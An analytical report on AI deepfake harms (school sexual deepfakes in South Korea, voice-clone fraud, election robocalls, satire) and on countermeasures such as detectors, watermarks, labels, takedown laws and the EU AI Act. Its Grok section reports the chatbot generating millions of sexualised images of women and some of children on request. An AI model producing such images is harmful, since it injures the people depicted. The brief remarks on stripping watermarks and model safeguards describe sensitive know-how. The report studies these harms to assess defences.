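Two families of deepfake harm can share a tool and a channel but differ in their aims and in the feelings they exploit. Before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, voters received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. Raza notes that investigative reporting and a law-enforcement subpoena established who was responsible. The calls were an attempt to influence an election, and they relied on voters' respect for a president. A fraudster could have used the same software and telephone network to ask a grandmother for bail money, relying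 on her affection for a grandchild.

### The South Korean school cases

In August 2024, South Koreans learned that pupils had been making sexual deepfakes of people at their own schools, including teachers. Raza reports that the cases involved more than 500 schools and that over 80% of the identified suspects were minors, though teenagers may be worse than adults at hiding their identities, which would inflate that share. The makers shared the pictures mainly in group chats on encrypted messaging services, which the systems that scan public platforms can't reach.

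Attending the same school was probably a large part of the cause. It gave the makers photographs, which did not need to be intimate. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, explain that a user can upload a yearbook picture or a social media post to an undressing service and get a fake nude back within minutes. School also gave the makers an audience. A fake picture of a pupil means little to a stranger, but everyone in a school chat knows who she is and may see her the next morning.

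The tool does not explain why so many cases came to light in one country, since people elsewhere could use similar software. A report cited by Ding and colleagues found nearly 90 affected schools worldwide, far fewer than Raza gives for South Korea alone, so the two figures cannot both be complete. Closed chats organised around schools may have been unusually common in South Korea, or South Koreans may have looked harder for victims once the first cases were known.

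South Korea responded by making it a crime to possess such images, but Qiwei and colleagues point out that the tools remained accessible. Some schools let students remove their photographs from the yearbook. That reduces the supply of pictures, but it puts the burden on potential victims, and their classmates can still photograph them.

Other evidence suggests that perpetrators often choose people they know. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of AI-made nudes on the anonymous forum 4chan, classified 55.78% of the people depicted as non-celebrities. It argues that earlier research missed this because these victims are scattered, their pictures do not travel far and the public pays them little attention. Non-celebrities may still be strangers to the person who asked for the picture, but the study also cites recent cases in which users targeted their own social circles. The *International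 AI Safety Report 2026* also mentions abuse by intimate partners. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh quotes a post asking whether readers had ever wanted to see "your neighbor or a girl you know" without clothes.

Scammers also exploit close relationships, but usually other people's. A caller who clones a grandson's voice to deceive his grandmother exploits the relationship between the two of them, and need not know the family.

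### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which at the time also owned the social network X. Anyone on X can mention Grok in a reply, and its answer appears publicly in the same thread. On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent, X offered users a feature for altering real photographs. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

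*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), an investigation for The New York Times, reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days up to 30 December and over 4.4 million in the next nine. Users had asked Grok, often in a few plain words, to undress women and children and put them in sexual poses.

Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The Times journalists used one AI model to find women and another to classify the pictures as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European organisation AI Forensics, used a Google model to describe each picture, with 100 checked by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, used a random sample and a statistical model.

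| Estimate | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 from 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing or coated in fluid meant to look sexual | About 65%, or just over 3 million |

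Much of the disagreement probably comes from definitions, since the Times counted only women. TechSpot reports an even higher share of 85%, calculated by the researcher Genevieve Oh. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone.

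None of the three estimates measured consent, and some people surely asked for a bikini picture of themselves. But Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok, for any purpose, were under somebody else's post. Some of the posts were by teenage girls who had asked for something innocent, such as a picture of themselves as a ballerina. Men then replied with requests to put the girl in a tiny bikini or an SS uniform. The uniform suggests that some of the men wanted to humiliate her as well as see her undressed.

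Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain why Grok was so easy to abuse. Making a fake nude used to take four steps: finding a capable tool, obtaining a picture of the person, generating the image in private and publishing it elsewhere. On X, the tool was built into the platform where the picture was already posted, and generating the image also published it.

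Publicity was probably a cause too. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the communities that sustain such imagery, notes that technical forums became much busier after the press covered an earlier undressing tool. Musk's post reached far more people than a news story about a niche program. The post came only two days after the editing feature, so the totals cannot show how much of the surge each caused.

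The tool and the channel also don't explain what people chose to make. Grok could produce political fakes, and Bouchaud found pictures of several heads of state and some Nazi and Islamic State propaganda. But only 6% of the images showed public figures, while more than half showed someone in minimal attire. The feature made many kinds of picture easier to produce, and a large share of its users wanted to undress women.

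X limited image generation to paying users around 9 January, which significantly reduced the number of images. The following week it said it would block requests for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing minimal attire had already dropped below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website. Conger and colleagues reported that people could still generate sexual content there in private.

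The abuse on X did not stop either. Fontana and colleagues used ten research accounts to collect about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and examined about 50,000 in which Grok had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as containing sexualised images of real people made on request. Checks by human annotators lowered the estimate to about 1,500, or 3%. The earlier figure of 53% measured minimal attire, which is a broader category, so the fall to 3% exaggerates the improvement. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the people depicted, slightly less than celebrities.

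Governments acted quickly at first. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok ten days later. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok, then opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That investigation was still unresolved on 3 December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) criticised X for never assessing Grok in its three annual risk reports. One of those reports had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

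In Britain, Ofcom began investigating X on 12 January. Three weeks later it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of regulation. British law thus treated the platform that spreads deepfakes separately from the tool that makes them, although the companies had already combined the two. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open in October but had narrowed to X's duties on illegal content. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

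### Undressing services and scam operations

Grok offered in one place what most makers of synthetic intimate imagery have had to get from separate businesses. Ding and colleagues mapped these businesses from more than a hundred sources and found 11 kinds of technology. Makers use training data, models and easy-to-use websites to create the images, and platforms and messaging services to distribute them. Forums, search engines, advertisements and app stores help customers find the tools. Developer platforms and hosting companies keep these services running, and payment processors collect the money.

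Few of these businesses exist to enable abuse. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 undressing websites, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and that Google's sign-in worked on 53. Another investigation found that 34 such services attracted over 24 million visitors in one month of 2023, partly through advertising on mainstream social media and rewards for referring other users. Academic researchers have also contributed unintentionally. Qiwei and colleagues report that members of one large deepfake forum shared links to software that cited 43 academic papers.

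Demand has also shaped the tools. Ding and colleagues mention an undressing app from 2019 that could not produce pictures of men because its developers had trained it only on pictures of women. In that case, misogyny came before the tool and shaped how it was built.

An undressing service sells its tool to large numbers of amateurs, many of whom may use it on one person they know, whereas an organised scam operation uses deepfakes on strangers as one part of a longer process. The operation also needs lists of people to contact, staff to keep conversations going and bank accounts to receive the money. Some of the largest operations run from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are victims of trafficking.

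Undressing services and scam operations use some of the same companies, such as advertising platforms and messaging services, and sextortion is part of both trades. But an undressing service would go out of business without its deepfake tool, while a scam operation would still have its workers, scripts and accounts.

### If generators vanished

To test how much AI matters to each family of harms, we can imagine that nobody could use it any longer to generate or alter images, video or speech, while cameras, telephones and ordinary editing programs kept working. Some harm would remain because it never involved AI, and some because perpetrators would find another method.

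Most fraud would remain without AI. In the FBI's figures for 2025, complaints that mentioned AI made up about 4% of losses, so even if all of those frauds had depended on AI, about 96% of the recorded losses would still have occurred. If victims had failed to notice AI in four cases out of five, about four fifths of the losses would remain. Some of the AI-assisted frauds would also remain. Before they had AI, criminals were already impersonating executives by email and phoning people while pretending to be their grandchildren in trouble, using tears and a bad line to explain why they sounded odd.

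Political deception would probably shrink even less if deepfakes disappeared. Someone made the video that ruined Ahok in Jakarta by cutting one word, and an ordinary editing program can slow a politician's speech. Raza found no documented case of a deepfake video decisively changing the result of a national election in 2024. That doesn't prove such videos had no effect, but their disappearance would undo little electoral damage that we know of. Raza considers the audio clip of Michal Šimečka the most-cited possible counterexample, though it dates from 2023. Someone released it during the media silence before the Slovak vote. A skilled mimic might have recorded something similar, and the silence would have protected it just as well.

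Satire would barely notice. Cartoonists and impersonators would carry on, and someone would have to draw the Pope's puffer jacket.

Harassment is different. Without AI, abuse with genuine intimate images would continue, since former partners would still have photographs and hidden cameras would still work. But a person who has never let anyone take an intimate picture of her is largely safe from that kind of abuse, whereas a generator needs only a picture of her face or one of her fully dressed. Before AI, a few people pasted a classmate's head onto another body, but it took time and some skill. Hardly any of the Grok images would exist if people had had to make them by hand. For comparison, Conger and colleagues report that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

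So without generators, most fraud and political deception would remain, but most synthetic intimate imagery would disappear, and its makers would have only partial substitutes. These are rough judgements about the present, and the one about fraud could change if AI replaced the people who now run scam conversations.

### Old crimes with a new tool

The test gives some support to the view that these harms are old crimes committed with a new tool. Raza sets out a version of this view as an objection to more research on detection. According to this objection, voice-clone scams succeed through social engineering, and fake nudes spread because of coercive social conditions and the way platforms distribute content. The effective remedies would then be platform rules, education and policing. Arup's information chief said much the same about the fraud on his company.

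Raza replies that synthetic media is a "force multiplier" that has changed both the scale of each harm and who suffers it. Scams with cloned voices reached their current volume only after consumers could buy voice-cloning tools, and abuse on the scale of the South Korean cases was impossible before schoolchildren had access to image generators.

The claim about scams is true but nearly a tautology, because voice-clone fraud requires voice clones. To show that voice cloning increased harm, Raza would need evidence that impersonation fraud as a whole grew faster than it would have otherwise, and the figures Raza cites do not isolate that effect. The rise in AI-made child abuse videos has a similar weakness as evidence, because a count of those videos cannot show whether they added to other abuse material or partly replaced it. It seems much more likely that they added to it, though, given how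 cheap they are to make.

The South Korean evidence is better because it covers who the victims were as well as the volume of abuse. Pupils could make sexual pictures of classmates and teachers who had never shared a sexual picture of themselves. Of the older crimes, only crude photomontage and secret filming allowed this, and both are harder to carry out on hundreds of people.

The objection may still hold for remedies even where Raza is right about the cause. Cars are a necessary cause of drink-driving deaths, but governments mostly act on the drinking. People can already download image generators and run them on their own computers, so removing them altogether is no longer an option.

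### Where a shared cause matters

Of the five causes, the families come closest to sharing the tool, though this depends on how broadly one describes it. Face swaps, voice clones and image generators all came out of advances in machine learning, and both pornographers and fraudsters can use a face-swapping program. But the tools are mostly separate products. The change to Grok in December 2025 made it easier to undress a stranger in an image, mock a politician or produce propaganda, but not to clone a voice.

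A shared tool matters most when content is generated, because its developer can then refuse requests for several kinds of harmful content. X's restrictions show that refusals can have a large effect within days. But the developer may still need a separate rule for each harm. A rule against putting real people in bikinis, for example, does not stop a fake picture of a minister taking a bribe.

The distribution channels partly overlap. Harassment, political deception and satire all use public social media, so one platform's moderators may deal with all three, as well as scam advertisements. They won't see deepfakes used in phone calls or shared in encrypted school chats.

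After that the causes differ, and so do the places to intervene. A bank can still stop a fraud after the victim has been deceived, because the criminal needs the money to arrive. Once a classmate has opened a fake nude, there is no later step to block. Payments matter to undressing services too, but the perpetrator pays the service before the image exists, so a card company would have to look for a different customer at a different time. American states have mostly targeted individual perpetrators. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on AI-made intimate images and found only five that explicitly target technology companies.

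This also limits how well a rise in one harm can predict a rise in another. The Grok surge was a good reason to expect similar abuse from any chatbot that edits strangers' photographs in public, but it gave little reason to expect more deepfake phone scams in which the caller poses as a grandson.

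## Which countermeasures work against which harms

Companies and regulators promote detectors, provenance records, watermarks and labels as countermeasures against every kind of deepfake. All four help people tell synthetic media from authentic recordings, so they mainly prevent harm that depends on confusing the two. Other measures, such as ringing a relative back before sending money, address a single kind of harm. Most of those work equally well when nobody has used AI.

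### Detectors

A detector is a program that estimates whether a file is synthetic. Its developers train a model on many genuine and fake recordings to tell them apart. The model gives each new file a score, and whoever runs the detector sets the threshold for flagging a file. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine recordings.

Early detectors looked for small flaws that generative adversarial networks left in pictures, but diffusion models leave different traces. Qiwei and colleagues describe a method that runs a picture backwards through a diffusion model, rebuilds it and measures how much the result differs from the original. The difference tends to be smaller for pictures made by a diffusion model than for photographs.

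Automated detection works only if new fakes resemble those in the training data and the file reaches the detector with its traces of synthesis intact. Phone calls are particularly difficult, as Raza explains. Phone networks compress speech, cut off some frequencies and cover up lost fragments, which distorts the traces. A warning also has to arrive while the victim is still on the line.

Even an accurate detector struggles when fakes are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one phone call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, and that a detector catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. Out of a million calls, the results would be:

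| | Cloned voice | Genuine voice |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 100 | 999,900 |
| Alerts | 95 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are correct, or about one in 100. For half of its alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one genuine call in 10,000. People who receive around a hundred false warnings for every true one will probably stop paying attention.

The same detector's alerts are correct much more often when it is used only on calls that are already suspicious. If one in 20 callers who urgently ask for money is using a cloned voice, about five in six alerts will be correct. But someone suspicious enough to run a detector could also hang up and ring the person the caller claims to be, which is more reliable.

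Some researchers would put most of their effort into the hard problem of detecting high-quality fake video of public figures. They argue that a detector that can handle the best fakes will also handle lower-quality ones. Raza replies that detectors already lose a good deal of accuracy when they move from one collection of public-figure videos to another, and finds almost no evidence that detectors that work on video also work on audio, or that those that work on stored files also work on live calls. Few researchers seem to have tested this, so one detector for all of these may still be possible, but it would be risky to rely on that.

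Detectors can help journalists examine a political clip, but other methods have mattered more so far. During Indonesia's 2024 election campaign, users and journalists identified a widely shared deepfake video of the dead dictator Suharto. In Slovakia, fact-checkers flagged the audio of Michal Šimečka based on its context. For intimate images, even a perfect detector would often be useless. Users of a forum devoted to sexual deepfakes, for example, already know that the files are fake.

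### Provenance records and watermarks

A provenance record works in the opposite direction, by documenting where a file came from instead of searching it for signs of fakery. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. It works roughly as follows:

1. A camera, editing program or image generator writes a list of statements about the file, such as when and how it was made.
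2. The software computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the picture's data, and adds it to the list.
3. It signs the list with a secret cryptographic key.
4. Any later program that supports the standard adds a signed entry for its own edits.
5. The viewer's software checks the signatures and computes the hash again. If someone has changed the picture without recording it, the two hashes differ.

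A valid provenance record shows that nobody has secretly altered the file since the last signature, but it does not show that the scene is real, since someone could use a signing camera to photograph a fake on a screen. A missing record proves little, because most genuine files have none. The system works only if the maker uses tools that support it, the channel keeps the record and the viewer looks at it.

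A phone scam meets none of these conditions. Raza points out that a live call carries no signature from the sender to check. American phone companies do sign caller ID data, but that helps confirm the number, not the voice.

A watermark is a pattern of tiny changes that a generator makes to the picture or sound itself. People cannot perceive the changes, but a matching decoder can check for them later. Google's SynthID works this way. A watermark can often survive cropping or a filter, and it remains when a website deletes the file's metadata. It identifies only the output of generators that use it, so a picture without a watermark is not necessarily authentic.

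Determined people can also remove watermarks. In a 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, the winning team removed 95.7% of the watermarks in the test images with little visible damage. In their 2025 paper *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo reported that after their attack, even the most resistant watermark they tested was detected only 43% of the time. These results apply only to the watermarks tested, and newer ones may be harder to remove. Most people who make fakes will not attempt anything so technical, but those with the most to gain from deception can. They can also choose a generator that adds no watermark.

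So far, carelessness by platforms may have mattered more than attacks. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, and it put the notice in a description they had to open. In a larger audit that month, Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-generated items on several platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them. Messaging services also recompress pictures when users send them, which Raza notes can degrade or destroy watermarks designed for the web.

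### Labels

A label is the part that viewers see. A platform may add one because it found a watermark or provenance record, a detector flagged the file, or the person who posted it said they used AI. The label works only if viewers notice it, believe it and let it change their judgement.

Warning people that a video is fake often doesn't stop it from influencing them. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky report three experiments, with 673 participants in total, in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or moral transgression. Some participants first read a warning that the video was fake. Most of them still relied on its content when judging whether the person was guilty, including people who said they believed the warning.

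Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out that their framing of the task affected the answers. People asked whether a stranger is guilty, with a confession as the main evidence, may assume that they are supposed to take the confession into account. But in the experiment described earlier, known fakes also damaged the reputations of two public figures. Labels probably reduce the harm from political fakes without removing it.

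Labelling sexual deepfakes as fake does not prevent most of the harm they cause. Prominent forums for such images already label them this way. In 2024, Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, considered two AI-generated nudes of famous women. It found labelling "not appropriate in this instance" because the harm came from people sharing and viewing the images, and not solely from confusion about whether they were real (quoted in Qiwei and colleagues). Participants in Kugler and Pace's survey took a similar view.

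Labels do little to prevent fraud because criminals have no reason to attach them. An employee who saw "AI-generated" under the finance chief's face would be unlikely to transfer US$25 million.

### Article 50 of the AI Act

European law now requires several of these measures. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, providers, which supply AI systems, must mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a form that software can read, and must make the output detectable. Deployers, which use the systems professionally, must disclose deep fakes to viewers no later than first exposure. The European Commission adds that viewers must be able to perceive the disclosure without special tools, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's invisible mark.

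Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December to mark their output, but deployers had to comply from the start. Nobody has to label deep fakes made before August. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies.

Independent experts drafted a voluntary code that explains how to comply with Article 50. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* page reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as adequate. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Article 50 requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. No single technique currently meets all four requirements, according to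 Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*. The code therefore calls for providers to use at least two layers of marking, normally a watermark and signed data attached to the file. Providers must also offer the public a free means of detection.

How much these duties achieve depends on who makes the deepfake. A student who makes a deepfake nude of a classmate usually has no duty to label it, even when posting it on social media, because the European Commission treats that as non-professional use. The company that provides the tool must still mark the image. A career scammer is probably a deployer, since the Commission counts any activity that regularly brings economic gain as professional. The scammer would then have to label the cloned voice of a grandson, but scammers will not comply. The duty is much more likely to work on political parties, advertisers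 and broadcasters, which can be identified and want to avoid fines. Satirists must also disclose their deepfakes, but in a way that does not spoil the work.

Platforms that only distribute other people's deepfakes are not deployers. The Commission encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 does not oblige them to, so the failures that The Washington Post and Indicator found could continue. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, a law firm's commentary, adds that a bad actor could strip the marks from a deepfake and spread the unmarked version widely. Platforms may have other legal duties, including under the Digital Services Act.

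The division of duties varies outside the EU. Smashing Magazine's *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling* (2026) notes that a Californian law on AI marking took effect on the same day as Article 50, and that South Korea's labelling rules began in January 2026 with a one-year grace period before enforcement. From January 2027, California will also require large platforms to tell users about provenance data in the files they host.

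Businesses have objected that Article 50 covers too much. Reuters' *AI-generated ads should be exempt from EU transparency rules, retail association says* (2026) describes a June letter in which Eurocommerce, whose members include Amazon and Ikea, asked the Commission to exclude advertisements that are not meant to mislead. The letter's examples included an AI-generated living room around a real sofa and "enhancing product visuals". The July guidelines partly granted the request, since a real product against an AI background is normally not a deep fake, but they still cover misleadingly flattering pictures of the product itself.

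In Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026), Paul Friedl argues that the marking duty offers one technical fix for many kinds of digital deception, which need different responses from platforms, public authorities, researchers and others. The duty is also weakest against malicious people, who can remove the marks or use systems that never add them. A free public detector may even help them by letting them check whether their changes have worked. Friedl would limit some detection tools to verified users and ask large AI companies to help build detectors that do not depend on marks.

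Friedl acknowledges that restricting access has a drawback. A local journalist or the parent of a bullied child may need a detector as much as a national newspaper does, but may find it harder to qualify as a verified user.

Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, argues that the threat behind Article 50 never really materialised, and worries mainly about text. Anthropic, an AI company, now watermarks its model's writing by making some words slightly more likely than others, a pattern that software can recognise in a long enough passage. It also marks text that the model has only corrected, although the code does not require this. People hostile to AI could use the mark to accuse a careful writer of cheating, because the mark is the same on a generated essay and an edited one.

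The worry about text is reasonable, but the claim that deepfakes are not much of a problem is true for political fakes at most, because harassment and fraud with synthetic media are common. Masnick could still reply that marking does little to stop harassment or fraud.

### Hash matching and the 48-hour rule

Hash matching finds copies of a known image, whether or not it is authentic. StopNCII.org, a free service run by a British charity, uses it for intimate images of adults. Someone who fears that a picture will spread selects it on their phone or computer, where software converts it into a hash. This hash describes the picture's general pattern of light and dark, so a resized copy has nearly the same hash, whereas the hash in a provenance record changes completely if anyone alters the file. Only the hash leaves the device, and participating platforms compare it with the hashes of their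 users' pictures and can block or remove close matches.

Hash matching works for genuine photographs as well as fakes, but the victim needs a copy of the image, and the platform has to take part. A new fake nude made from the same original photo has a different hash, so someone with an image generator can replace a blocked image in seconds.

The Oversight Board's two cases show how much removal can depend on whether an image is in Meta's database of banned images. The American woman's picture was already there, and Meta's software removed a new copy automatically. The Indian woman's picture was not. A user reported it, but Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without a review, then closed the user's appeal in the same way. Meta told the Board that it had relied on news coverage when it added the American woman's picture, but a student whose classmates make a fake of her can't expect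 news coverage.

Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the United States has required websites and apps that mainly host users' content to provide a way for people, famous or not, to request the removal of intimate images of them published without their consent. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, must sign a request that identifies the image and its location, states in good faith that the person did not consent, and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforces these removal requirements.

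The takedown procedure covers both genuine and synthetic images, so a victim does not have to prove which kind hers is. She still has to find each post herself. Two days is also a long time to wait for removal in a school, where most of the people whose opinion matters to her may see the picture within hours. The procedure extends only to "known identical copies" of a reported image, so it offers little help against a new variation. The operator of an encrypted chat may be unable to look for copies at all.

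The Act may also lead platforms to remove too much. It protects a platform that removes lawful material in good faith and sets no penalty of its own for a false request, so a platform that is unsure about an image has good reason to delete it. Removing too much may be acceptable for intimate images, which seldom contribute to public debate. A similar rule for political deepfakes would be more dangerous, because a candidate could use it to suppress an embarrassing genuine video just before a vote.

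Raza suggests running detection on users' own devices to catch pictures that circulate in closed chats. A small program would examine an image before the messaging app encrypted it. This might stop a nude that no platform could see, but the software would also inspect people's private pictures, including those that adults exchange willingly.

### Call-backs and payment delays

A call-back protects against fraud by moving the conversation to a channel the criminal does not control. Someone who receives an urgent request hangs up, finds the supposed caller's number from a source other than the request, and calls it. Families can also agree on a password, and companies can require a second employee to approve large payments.

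These checks do not depend on how the fake was made, so a better voice clone does not weaken them, and they also stop human mimics. They work only if the victim thinks to check, and scammers use secrecy, panic or the authority of a boss to prevent that. A compulsory company procedure is therefore safer than advice, because an employee can follow it without having to accuse the finance chief of being an impostor.

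A payment delay helps when the victim has already believed the story. Since October 2024, British payment companies have been able to hold a transfer for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, which gives them time to contact the customer or the police. The Arup employee sent the money over about a week, so delays of this length could have kept some of it recoverable even if nobody had questioned the video call. Delays also inconvenience honest customers, such as house buyers, and a bank that stops too many payments will face complaints.

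Payment delays and verification by phone do little against other deepfake harms. A delay might help someone who has paid a blackmailer over a fake nude, but it cannot stop the blackmailer from publishing the image. Voters cannot all phone a politician to ask whether a recording is genuine, although a journalist can do so and publish the answer.

### Refusals and bans on undressing tools

A company that runs an image generator can refuse harmful requests at several points. It can check the user's written instructions, check whether an uploaded photograph shows a real person, and check the result for nudity before releasing it. The restrictions on Grok sharply reduced sexualised images on X, but they did not cover Grok's own app and website.

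Training image generators to refuse harmful requests does not help when a service exists to undress people. The EU's new ban on such systems also covers child sexual abuse material, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Regulators can act against a company with customers and payment accounts, but will have more trouble reaching an anonymous operator abroad.

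Bans often move abuse elsewhere. Qiwei and colleagues report that when Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, banned models that imitate real people, the models reappeared on Hugging Face, a similar site. After Britain made it a crime to share synthetic intimate imagery, abuse moved to encrypted apps and to platforms that ignored the law.

However, users can't always move easily to another service. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes closed permanently in May 2025 after an essential service provider withdrew. Some of its users have probably gone elsewhere, but they lost a large archive and an established marketplace. A teenager who can no longer find an undressing app through an advertisement may not search for one.

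People can also try to protect their photographs in advance with programs that add faint noise to a picture, which makes it harder for an AI model to learn the person's face. This places a heavy burden on them, because they have to treat every picture before it goes online, including those that friends and schools post.

### The measures compared

The table shows what each measure could do if people used it competently, along with the main obstacle. The last column shows how each measure would affect satire, since most satire involves no harm to prevent.

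| Measure | Harassment | Fraud | Political deception | Satire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Weak: viewers often know the image is fake | Weak on ordinary calls: false alarms swamp true ones | Moderate: helps fact-checkers | Finds AI but cannot recognise a joke |
| Provenance record | Weak: origin does not establish consent | None on live calls: no signature to check | Moderate: helps news outlets authenticate footage | Little effect: the joke does not need authentication |
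| Watermark | Indirect: helps platforms find AI nudes | Weak: scammers can choose unmarked tools | Moderate: catches careless makers | Little effect unless a platform displays a notice |
| Label | Weak: exposure continues | Weak: scammers will not add one | Moderate: some influence remains | May prevent confusion or spoil the joke |
| Hash matching and removal | Strong for known images on participating platforms | Weak: each live call is new | Limited: news reports may contain the same clip | Risk of mistaken removal |
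| Call-back | None: the harm needs no deception | Strong: reaches the real person | Limited: journalists can check, voters cannot | None |
| Payment delay | Slight: may recover money from blackmail | Strong: works after the deception succeeds | None: no payment to stop | None |
| Refusal by a generator | Strong against casual makers | Weak: an ordinary face or sentence looks harmless | Moderate: needs rules about real politicians | Can block legitimate parody |
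| Ban on undressing tools | Strong if regulators can reach the supplier | None: scams need no nudity | None, except for sexual smears | Almost none |

No measure in the table is strong against more than one family of harms, and none is strong against political deception. The strongest measures against harassment and fraud work without anyone having to establish whether AI produced the material. Voters need to know what is true, and finding that out often depends on ordinary reporting about where a clip came from and whether the event took place.

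### Duties on the companies that make generators

The case for shared measures is strongest when they are built into the image generator. When a company releases a generator, nobody knows whether a particular user will make a nude, a fraudulent advertisement or a joke. The company can cover millions of users by adding refusals, watermarks and usage records to that one product. Without these measures, each school, bank and platform has to deal with the results on its own.

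A platform could also combine a watermark decoder with nudity-detection software and hold AI-made nudes of apparently real people for review before publication, so that the victim would not have to find the picture first. This would delay some harmless images, including those that people make of themselves, and would miss unmarked fakes and genuine photographs. If the AI provider also kept records of what each account generated, the police might be able to trace the maker, which would help in cases of harassment, fraud and political deception.

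Voice-cloning companies can also require the speaker to read out a random sentence, which is hard to do with a recording taken from social media. This check would obstruct a fake call from a grandson, a false message from a president and an invented rant by a school principal, though it would also prevent unauthorised parody. In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six voice-cloning products and found that four had no meaningful technical safeguard of this kind. Users typically only had to tick a box to confirm that they had the right to clone the voice.

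These duties are much weaker when people run a model on their own computers. An open-source licence does not exempt a complete AI system from Article 50, but if developers supply only the underlying model, the European Commission only encourages them to build in marks. Even when developers add protections, a skilled user can often remove them from a downloaded model.

How much duties on mainstream AI companies reduce harm depends on who causes it. A large scam operation can pay someone to set up an unrestricted voice model, and a well-funded political campaign could do the same. Many people who make fake nudes of people they know are amateurs who depend on whatever service is easiest to find. The duties would obstruct those who use a mainstream chatbot, such as the one on X, but not pupils who use a dedicated undressing app. A regulator, an app store or a payment company would have to act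 against the app itself.

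## Telling satire from political deception

An image generator that refuses every request to fake a politician will block some deceptive images, but also many satirical ones. To block only the deceptive images, someone has to be able to tell the two apart.

Satire uses humour, irony or exaggeration to criticise people and institutions. Parody imitates the style of a particular person or work "for comic effect or ridicule", a Supreme Court phrase that the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California quotes in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). The two overlap when a comedian parodies a campaign advertisement to mock the candidate.

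A parody and a political lie can use the same technique on the same subject with equal realism. Both can put invented words into a candidate's cloned voice, and a parody has to resemble its target for the joke to work. A satirist usually wants the audience to realise the words are invented, whereas a deceiver does not, but software that examines the file cannot detect that intent.

Audiences do not always recognise satire. The Babylon Bee is an American satirical site with more than 20 million monthly viewers. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii in *The Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez* (2026), readers have mistaken its articles for real news and fact-checkers have examined them. Some of its invented headlines later came true.

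### Two cloned voices

A few days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to urge them to stay home and save their vote for November. People who vote in a primary can still vote in November, so the call misled voters about how elections work as well as who was speaking.

Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, describe the legal response to the calls. Prosecutors charged the political consultant behind them under existing state laws against voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone networks, fined him $6 million under its rules on falsified caller ID. Neither action required a law about AI. But in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of every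 state charge. His lawyers had argued that the state laws did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary and Biden was not a declared candidate on the ballot.

The second case began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a parody of a campaign advertisement for then Vice President Kamala Harris. In it, a clone of Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled the video as parody and added a notice that it contained edited or generated material. Elon Musk then shared it on X without mentioning that it was a parody or that it contained such material.

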